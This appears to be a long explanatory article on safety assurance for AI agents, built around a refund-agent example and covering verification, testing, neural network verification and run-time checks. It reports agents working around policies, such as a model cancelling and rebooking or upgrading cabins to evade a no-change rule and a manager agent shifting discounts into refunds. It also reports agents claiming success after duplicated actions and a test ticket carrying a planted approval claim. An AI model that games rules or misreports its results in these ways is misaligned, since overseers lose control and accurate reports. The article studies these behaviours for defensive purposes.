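# Safety Assurance for AI Agents: Formal Verification and Testing When Specifications Are Incomplete

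## What does it mean to assure that an agent is safe?

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm, and using that evidence to decide whether to use the system. An AI agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions, such as tool calls or movements, in pursuit of a goal. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, adds that agents do this "without constant human intervention". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies the ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative models. For example, an agent that misinterprets a refund policy and has access to the payment system can send money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

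Evidence that an agent is safe comes mainly from formal verification and testing. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case that a model allows. Testing means running the system in a limited number of cases and looking for failures. Both depend on a definition of safety, a description of the agent's environment and assumptions about how people will use it, all of which are incomplete in practice.

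### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to handle customer complaints. The model can look up orders, pay refunds and send questions to a manager. The shop's one rule is that the model must not pay a refund above £200 without a manager's approval. Such limits are ordinary. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for complaint handling, sets a goodwill limit of 200 US dollars per case to approximate the authority of frontline staff. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small credit but needs the finance department's approval for a larger refund.

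When written precisely, the £200 rule is a specification, which states exactly what the agent must or must not do. A utility function, by contrast, is a numerical score of outcomes that developers build or train the agent to raise. The shop might score each conversation by the customer's satisfaction rating minus the cost of the refund. If that score puts too much weight on satisfaction, the agent can obey the £200 rule in every conversation and still give away far more than the shop wants.

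An environment model, which some papers call a world model, is a formal description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Here it would cover the order database, the payment system and the messages that customers can send. The deployment context is the users, tools, tasks and other systems that the agent meets in real use. It can change after developers have written the environment model.

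### The verification question

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool that takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, P (Φ in the paper). The tool outputs yes or no, depending on whether S satisfies P when operating in E, written S, E ⊨ P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the traditional form has only a system and a property, and that engineers often add E when the system keeps interacting with its environment, to make their assumptions about that environment explicit. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system.

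The claim ranges over runs. A run is one complete history of messages, tool calls and replies, and S, E ⊨ P means that P is true of every run that S and E can produce together. For the refund agent, P might read:

*For every refund r in the run, the amount of r is at most £200, or a manager approved r before the agent paid it.*

Even "approved" needs a careful definition. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a support ticket with a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. P should therefore refer to a record that only a manager can create, not to anything in the conversation.

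When the answer is no, the tool typically also returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks P. If the agent's software stores approval as a single flag for the whole conversation, the tool might return a run in which a manager approves £250 for a broken lamp, the customer then asks for £400 for a sofa, and the agent pays because the flag is still on. The developer then has to work out whether S, E or P is at fault. Here it is S, and the repair is to tie each approval to one refund. In other cases, E is at fault because it allows behaviour that the real payment system could never show, or P needs rewriting because the shop finds the run acceptable.

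A yes means that no run of the model breaks P. This result carries over to the shop only if the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, including S, E, P and the proof tool. A yes can also be too easy to get. An agent that refuses every refund satisfies P, and so will most agents if E contains only customers who ask for less than £200.

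### Verification and validation

A proof that the agent obeys the £200 rule does not show that the shop chose the right rule. Engineers have long distinguished verification, which covers the first matter, from validation, which covers the second. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* uses Barry Boehm's 1984 summary of validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" IEEE, the engineering association behind the standard on the subject, similarly contrasts conforming to requirements (verification) with satisfying the intended use (validation). Verification in this broad sense includes testing as well as proof, and formal verification is the part that uses proof.

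For an agent, validation must also cover the environment model, because a wrong E undermines a proof as much as a wrong P does. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains why this matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Programmers define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it, whereas an AI system often works in an environment that its designer knows only in part. The paper suggests verifying instead that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This result is useful but narrower, since the agent's knowledge may be wrong.

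No proof tool can carry out validation alone, because validation also needs evidence from sources such as interviews, incident records and trials. That evidence has to show that P matches what the shop's owners want and that E matches how the payment system behaves.

### Testing also needs a specification

Testing checks a finite number of runs instead of every run. A team might put the refund agent through 5,000 conversations with real or simulated customers and check what it pays. The team doesn't need to write a model of S, because it runs the actual software. If the agent makes even one unapproved payment of £250, the team has an actual counterexample. But 5,000 conversations without a violation don't prove that the next one will be safe. Even a repeat of an old conversation can turn out differently, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The strength of the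 evidence from a clean record depends on how closely the tests match the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations that the agent will meet in real use.

Someone must also decide which results count as failures. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports whether a year is a leap year. When the program answers no for 1900, a tester can't mark that correct without knowing that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The part of a test that makes this decision is called the test oracle. In the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, language models wrote the oracle or served as it, and just over half of the studies reached a verdict without a specification. Such a verdict may be based on the code's current behaviour or on what the model learned in training, but it is harder for a developer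 to defend.

The answer is less clear for customer service than for leap years. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for service agents. The benchmark's automatic grader compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants are not necessarily right, since a customer who gets a forbidden refund may call the conversation a success. But a failure rate for the refund agent would mean little unless the shop said whose definition of failure it used.

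### A gap in the specification

A customer complains about a £300 order. The agent pays £150, the customer complains again, and the agent pays another £150. Neither payment exceeds £200, so the run satisfies P even though no manager approved anything. A proof tool would accept this run, and so would a test that compares each payment with £200. The shop wanted to cap how much the agent could give away without approval, but the rule it wrote caps only each payment.

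A limit per order, or per case as in the complaint-handling benchmark, closes this gap, but others remain. P covers only payments, so the agent can promise a customer £900 in writing without violating P. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* tests a very similar case, in which a customer demands a refund far above the limit and the necessary approval does not exist. The agent answers wrongly if it promises the money anyway or claims to have passed the request to the finance department.

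Agents find such gaps on their own. Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings. The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one. In other runs it upgraded the passenger to a cabin that allowed changes, changed the flight, and in some cases moved the passenger back down. When one simulated customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, the model's written reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". The grader marked these runs as failures because the expected answer was a refusal. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other errors in the tasks and grading, the model's airline score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored almost the same, rose from 70% to 77.4%.

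Anthropic also found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. This is encouraging, but such a statement helps only with loopholes that somebody has already noticed.

Blocking one form of a behaviour can also cause it to reappear in another. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, and in the second phase another agent became its manager, partly to curb careless discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The word "manager" in the refund rule may need as much attention as the £200 figure, especially if the shop ever gives that job to software.

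### A gap in the environment model

Suppose the shop now caps total refunds at £200 per order and proves that its agent keeps to the cap. A customer has a fair claim to £150. The agent sends one request, the payment system does not answer in time, and software between the two silently sends the request again. Both requests go through, so the customer receives £300, while the agent's records show £150. The proof is still valid for E, in which every request takes effect exactly once. The shop could rewrite P to limit the refunds the agent requests instead of the money customers receive. That would remove the discrepancy from the proof, but the shop would still have overpaid by £150.

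*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions, using 25,930 episodes in a simulated set of services. The refund tool in the simulation is safe to repeat, so the duplicates come from other actions, such as charges, posts and emails. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, leading models instructed to act exactly once checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. They duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Agents reported success in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate.

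Li proves that more careful checking does not solve the case of the delayed request. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, which is a timeout and then no sign of the payment. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must at some point send it again, so it will pay twice if the first request was only delayed and the delay is long enough. A known upper limit on the delay would help, because the agent could wait that long before checking for the payment, but few services document one.

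The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Offering keys on every such action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agent still has to reuse the right key when it retries. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family made no such mistakes.

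### A gap in the picture of deployment

Even if the shop gets its rule and its payment system right, customers may learn to exploit the agent. Suppose some discover that a story of bereavement, a photograph of a broken item and a request for £195 usually succeed, and they post the method online. Every refund still stays under the cap, and a proof that covers any message a customer could send still holds. But the evidence about the agent's judgement no longer applies, because the shop measured how often the agent paid undeserved claims before customers had learned this method.

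Agents perform differently with different users. Zhou and colleagues tested the same agent on the same tasks and recorded a success rate of 63.6% with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers were more polite, volunteered details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept each task fixed and varied only the simulated user, and task performance again changed, both in customer service and in other fields.

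Neither study followed customers who learn over time, though Project Vend came closer. In the first phase, Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. Better instructions later made it less generous, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals, but they tried other tricks. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive. When the staff lost interest, Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found their own ways to get things for free.

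## How is an agent's decision-making proved safe, and how far does that scale?

Suppose for now that the specification P and the environment model E are right. The claim S, E ⊨ P covers every run, and a run can be of any length, so nobody can list them all. Proofs therefore use states instead of runs. A state is everything about the agent and its environment that affects what can happen next, such as a robot's position and speed.

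### Inductive invariants

The basic tool is an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that no unsafe state satisfies. If such a condition exists, the system cannot reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a line on the floor that it must not cross. Its distance from the line is d metres and its speed is v metres per step, both whole numbers. At each step the robot raises its speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1 (never below zero), then moves forward by the new speed. The safety property is d ≥ 0.

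That property is not itself an inductive invariant. A robot with d = 1 and v = 3 satisfies it, but even if the robot brakes to 2, it ends up a metre over the line. The proof needs a stronger condition that leaves room to stop. A robot that brakes at every step travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stands still, which suggests the condition

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Suppose the robot always picks the highest available speed that keeps this condition true. It starts at rest 10 metres from the line, and 10 ≥ 0. If the condition is true now and the robot is moving, braking will keep it true, because

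d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2,

and the last expression is the stopping distance at the new speed. A robot at rest can stay at rest. So the robot always has at least one acceptable choice. Since v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, no state beyond the line satisfies the condition, and the robot never crosses.

These few lines cover runs of every length. Finding the condition is hard because the safety property doesn't mention stopping distances, so somebody has to think of them. For a large language model, the condition might have to describe billions of internal numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand.

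### Model checking and reachability analysis

Model checking takes less insight. When a system has finitely many states, a program can begin with the starting states, add every state reachable in one step, and repeat until it finds no new ones. If it reaches an unsafe state, the path to that state is a counterexample. For the robot, the search finds eight states, written as (d, v): (10, 0), (9, 1), (7, 2), (4, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where the robot stays. Together, these states form an inductive invariant.

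Each additional on/off component can double a system's number of states, so 40 components can produce about a trillion. Modern model checkers use formulas to represent large groups of states at once, which often helps a great deal but does not prevent this growth in the worst case.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physical system usually has infinitely many states. Reachability analysis handles them by computing sets of states the system can reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools analysed neural networks that steer simulated physical systems. In one task, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road at about 30 metres per second. Another car, between 90 and 110 metres along the road and slightly faster, suddenly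 brakes. The tool must prove that for five seconds the gap stays at or above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds.

The network makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. A tool takes the whole set of starting states, bounds the accelerations the network could output anywhere in that set, and uses the equations of motion to bound where the cars could be 0.1 seconds later. It repeats this for the remaining 49 decisions. Each set is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the result is a proof of safety. If one does, the collision may be real or a false alarm caused by the over-approximation. Because each set is computed from the previous one, the excess tends to grow. One remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse them separately.

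The resulting guarantee is narrower than the robot's, covering only five seconds, one braking manoeuvre and one set of equations. It also depends on how timing is modelled. One of the four tools, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it analyses a slightly different system.

Tools can also prove invariants for neural controllers, which hold without a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark called cersyve. In each task, a small network marks out a region of safe states, and the tool must show that the region contains no forbidden state and that the controller always keeps the system inside it. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the systems they control have two to six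 state variables.

### Bounding what a neural network can output

All of this depends on bounding a network's output over a whole set of inputs. In a simple network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output.

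A tiny example shows how this goes wrong. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

Here y is always 0, because it is the difference between two equal ReLU values computed from the same x. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value but doesn't track that both values depend on the same x. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is sound, since it contains the true answer, but it is too wide to prove even that y ≤ 0.5.

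Symbolic bounds preserve some of that connection by using expressions in x instead of numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line x/2. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same reasoning at least −1/2. This bound is twice as tight, but it still isn't 0, because no straight line can match ReLU on both sides of zero.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the bend. When x is between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are 0, so y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs equal x, so the symbolic calculation gives y = x − x = 0. The symbolic calculation is still needed on the positive half, because interval arithmetic would subtract one range of 0 to 1 from another and get −1 to 1.

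In a real network, any neuron whose total could be positive or negative may need such a split, so n of these neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these splits as what limits the approach, because the rest of the network is linear and standard algorithms handle it easily.

Better programming is unlikely to remove the worst case. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete, and every known general method for solving NP-complete problems can take exponential time. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe turns logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, so that finding an input that produces a certain output solves the puzzle. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

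Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case, and tools exploit this with a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds first, split a neuron only when the bounds are too loose, and drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property. If a few well-chosen splits are enough to decide whether the property holds, the tool never checks most of the 2ⁿ cases individually.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

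The best-known early success was proving properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property is that the network must not advise that the sky is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. With 300 neurons, a proof might have to cover as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

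In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver for these networks that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only when repairs are not enough. This let it handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. The original runs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

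By 2026, verifying ACAS Xu had become routine. VNN-COMP 2026 set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, typically needed less than three seconds. Part of the speedup comes from running on graphics processors. The tools found counterexamples showing that the network violated the property in more than 40 of the 186 combinations, which is why even a long-studied network still needs checking.

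α,β-CROWN combines symbolic bounds with branch and bound. On the competition's main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which uses similar bounds but never splits, produced only 544 proofs, though it also returned results on fewer benchmarks. Second place went to Vibecheck, a tool that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

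The 94% is a poor measure of how much of AI is verifiable, because participants propose the benchmarks and often filter or simplify them to suit the tools. Yearly totals don't measure progress either, because the problem set changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool solved 2,575 problems, but from a different and smaller set. The sizes and properties of the networks are more informative, and the table lists some of those from 2026.

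| Network | Parameters | What the tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Every point in a small region of inputs gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 each | Ten rules about the advice in particular kinds of encounter |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label |
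| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels never change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all of 150,528 pixel values never change the label |

α,β-CROWN left only 209 problems unsolved on the main track, so it must have settled at least 191 of the 400 about the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. Verification therefore reaches networks with millions of parameters. But most of the image properties concern tiny changes to one particular photograph. This is called local robustness, and a proof of it for 200 photographs gives no guarantee about the next one. It doesn't show that the label was right in the first place, either.

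The number of parameters can also be misleading. Some questions about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, so they leave out most of the network's possible behaviour. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they use the same kind of architecture as language models, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. To keep them manageable, the benchmark uses versions with only two or three layers and a simpler replacement for one standard component. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

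Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave the verification tool α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems. About 5% remained unsettled. One classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tool could prove the label correct and robust for 66.0%. When the permitted change to each pixel was four times as large, the corresponding classifier labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove 35.5%. Even among networks trained for verification, a larger network can yield fewer proofs. A wider version of the first classifier labelled 85.4% of images correctly, but the tool could prove only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3% of the problems.

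Another response is to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. One competitor, NNV, includes a statistical method that offers only this weaker guarantee but handles large networks better.

### The distance to language models

None of the competition's benchmarks involves a model that writes text. The closest are two sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generated rephrasings of a sentence, converted those too, and drew the smallest box around the results. The tool has to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

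That proof covers only the small network and takes the language model's output as given. A user may also find a rephrasing that falls outside the box. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. This is sensible, but a proof about the filter guarantees much less than a proof about the whole agent would.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers. Sasaki and colleagues say that existing methods cannot yet handle very large networks in real-world use.

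Other problems may be harder than size. A message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Some rules are easy to state over all of them, such as "never request a refund above £200". But nobody has a formula for the set of messages in which a customer lies about a bereavement, so a tool cannot check a rule about lying customers. The agent also runs its network once for every token it writes and feeds each token back in, then reads replies from tools and customers. As with the braking car, any looseness in the bounds can build up from one pass to the next, and a conversation may need thousands of passes instead of the car's 50.

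With the tools of 2026, then, the shop cannot expect a useful proof about the decisions of the refund agent's language model. It could get one about a much simpler decision-maker, such as a short program or a small neural network that takes a few numbers as input.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out such proofs, however good the tools become. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

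No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible refund agent, whether it obeys the £200 rule. For any program A, we can write an agent that runs A and then, if A ever stops, pays the customer £10,000 without approval. This agent obeys the rule exactly when A runs forever. A procedure that could judge every refund agent could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

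Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent a proof about one particular program, such as the proof about the warehouse robot. An agent that refuses all refunds is just as easy to verify. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as neural network verification tools do when they run out of time. A developer who gets that result can change the design until the checker accepts it. Programmers already work this way with compilers that reject some harmless programs because they can't confirm that the types of data match.

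Rice's theorem is also largely irrelevant to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of operations. Because a computer stores each input with limited precision, a tool could in principle try every input, and the obstacle is the computing time required. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can keep working indefinitely with as much memory as it needs, since it can then carry out any computation.

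Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a more careful version of the argument, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AGI while being infallible (never wrong), complete (able to recognise every safe system) and tractable (always reasonably fast). He derives similar limits for systems that modify themselves after certification and for the class of all finite computers. The latter result answers the objection that real machines have limited memory.

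Designers can accept this result and give up completeness, which means their checker will fail to recognise some safe systems. The loss is small if the checker can still recognise some useful agents, but very large if it can't recognise any. The evidence so far is discouraging for large networks, since even the modest image classifiers above became harder to verify as they grew. But that evidence covers only current networks and tools, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether someone could build a capable agent whose safety is easier to prove.

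### Does every safe system have a proof?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues almost the opposite. He reasons from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists, and that a complex system without such a proof is very likely unsafe. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, warns that malicious AGIs will probably find and exploit the vulnerabilities of any system for which no safety proof exists.

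By the completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. This is too weak for Omohundro's argument, because a safety property that "really holds" is true in one particular model, the one in which steps are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The usual axioms of arithmetic also have models that contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra ones larger than all of them. The claim "at every step n, the agent obeys the rule" can be true for every ordinary n and still fail at an extra number in one of these models. The agent is then safe, because no real run ever reaches such a step. But the claim can't be proved from the axioms, because anything they prove is true in all their models.

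Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that an agent can be safe even when a given set of axioms can't prove it. Suppose a refund agent checks one possible proof per step, working through every proof from the standard axioms of set theory, and pays out £10,000 if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, it never pays. But proving this from the same axioms would also prove them consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency. Someone could prove the agent safe by adding a stronger axiom, but the stronger set would then be unable to prove a similar agent safe.

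Turing's result leads to the same conclusion. If one fixed set of true axioms could prove every true claim that a program never stops, anyone could find out whether a given program stops by running it while searching through all the proofs from those axioms. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every program.

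In Omohundro's favour, no developer would build an agent like that. If a system has finitely many states, or if its runs have a fixed maximum length and finitely many possible inputs, every safety property it has can be proved by checking all the cases. That proof may be far too long for any computer to produce, however, since even a 300-neuron network has 2³⁰⁰ potential cases. The lack of a known proof is therefore weak evidence of danger, because finding one may simply take too much computation. Any proof also relies on axioms about the environment that may be false.

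Omohundro's advice to build systems around properties that people can prove does not depend on the completeness theorem, and these objections do not undermine it. He does not expect proofs about the internals of large language models to be practical. Instead, he would let the model compute anything but require each proposed action to come with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof before the action was carried out.

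## What does a proved check on an agent's actions guarantee?

Omohundro's design requires the model to supply a proof with every action. A simpler design instead puts a small program, called a run-time check, between the model and the world. The program inspects each proposed action and blocks any that break a rule. Engineers can verify the program without understanding the language model, because the proof is about the program and covers every action the model could propose.

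### Building a check for the refund agent

The refund agent's model never calls the payment system directly. It submits typed actions, which are requests in a fixed form such as refund(order, amount), with an existing order number and a positive amount. The program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. This step matters for safety because, if the program accepted negative amounts, a request for −£500 could lower the running total and make room for more real refunds.

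For each order o, the program keeps its own record of T(o), the total that the agent has refunded without a manager's approval. The model can't edit this record, so nothing a customer writes can change it. Refunds that a manager has approved go through a separate action and don't count towards T(o).

When the model proposes a refund of £a on order o, the program applies the rule

T(o) + a ≤ 200.

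If the rule holds, the program adds a to T(o) and then makes the payment. Otherwise it uses its safe fallback, which is to pay nothing and pass the request to a manager.

T(o) ≤ 200 is an inductive invariant because the total starts at 0, an allowed refund raises it to 200 at most, and a blocked refund leaves it unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so the result holds whether the refunds the model requests are correct, mistaken or deliberately excessive. The shop can also replace the model without redoing the proof.

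The shop's original rule, a ≤ 200, could be used in the same program with an equally valid proof, but it would still let the agent refund a £300 order in two payments of £150. Under the rule on totals, the program allows the first payment and blocks the second, because the total would reach £300, which is over the limit. The two requests are identical, so only a rule that uses the record can distinguish them. A customer could still get past this rule by spreading a claim over two orders, and preventing that would require a total per customer.

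The program must also handle one request at a time. If it checked two £150 requests before recording either, both would pass because the recorded total would still be zero.

Rules can use the history in other ways. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes rules for an airline agent. One allows a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of the booking. Another allows a refund only if the amount comes from a reservation the agent has looked up.

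Blocking actions can enforce a rule only if some particular action would break it. An agent can break the rule "Answer every complaint" by doing nothing, which leaves no action to block. He et al. encountered this problem with a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Their system looks for the required step in the agent's plan beforehand and checks again at the end of the task.

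### Shields

Refusing a refund can never break the cap, so the refund program only has to check the proposed action. Moving machines are harder to protect. Suppose the warehouse robot is 4 metres from the line and moving at 3 metres per step. If it speeds up to 4, it reaches the line without crossing it, so a check that looks one step ahead would allow the move. On the next step, even braking to 3 would carry the robot 3 metres past the line. A better check uses the invariant d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which would allow only braking from the original position and speed.

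In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute such checks automatically. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous ones. A check called a shield prevents this during and after training.

To build a shield, an algorithm treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent within those states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one.

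The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, but it needs a model of the environment. The model can be much coarser than reality, as long as it is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every behavior the real environment can produce. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. If the real brakes are weaker than the model allows, the shield may act too late.

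### The Simplex design

Computing every safe action is often impractical for a complicated machine, but the Simplex design needs only one verified backup controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes how an unverified, advanced controller normally runs the machine while the simple, verified one stands by. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how far the machine can move before the next check.

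The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

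Engineers have to estimate the set of recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that too large an estimate is unsafe, while too small an estimate makes the backup take over early and reduces performance. For example, an Auto GCAS that pulled up at 10,000 feet would be very safe but would prevent pilots from flying low.

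The backup controller doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s. The controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

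Software agents can also reach states where no allowed action leads to a good outcome. Suppose an airline agent cancels a booking to make a new one, and a rule then blocks the new booking. The agent has broken no rule, but the passenger has lost their seat. A check that only refuses actions can't restore the seat.

### The PocketFlow proof

Most developers connect a model to its tools with an existing agent framework, software that turns the model's outputs into actions and carries them out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework. They believe this is the first such proof for any agent framework.

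They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the Dafny code, the AI model is a procedure with no contents that returns an action. Dafny knows nothing about how the procedure chooses, so it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every action that fits PocketFlow's interface, which has four types. Moon and Varshney proved that, whatever the model returns:

- the agent reads files only at paths that begin with the name of its workspace folder;
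- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it never exceeds a fixed number of steps.

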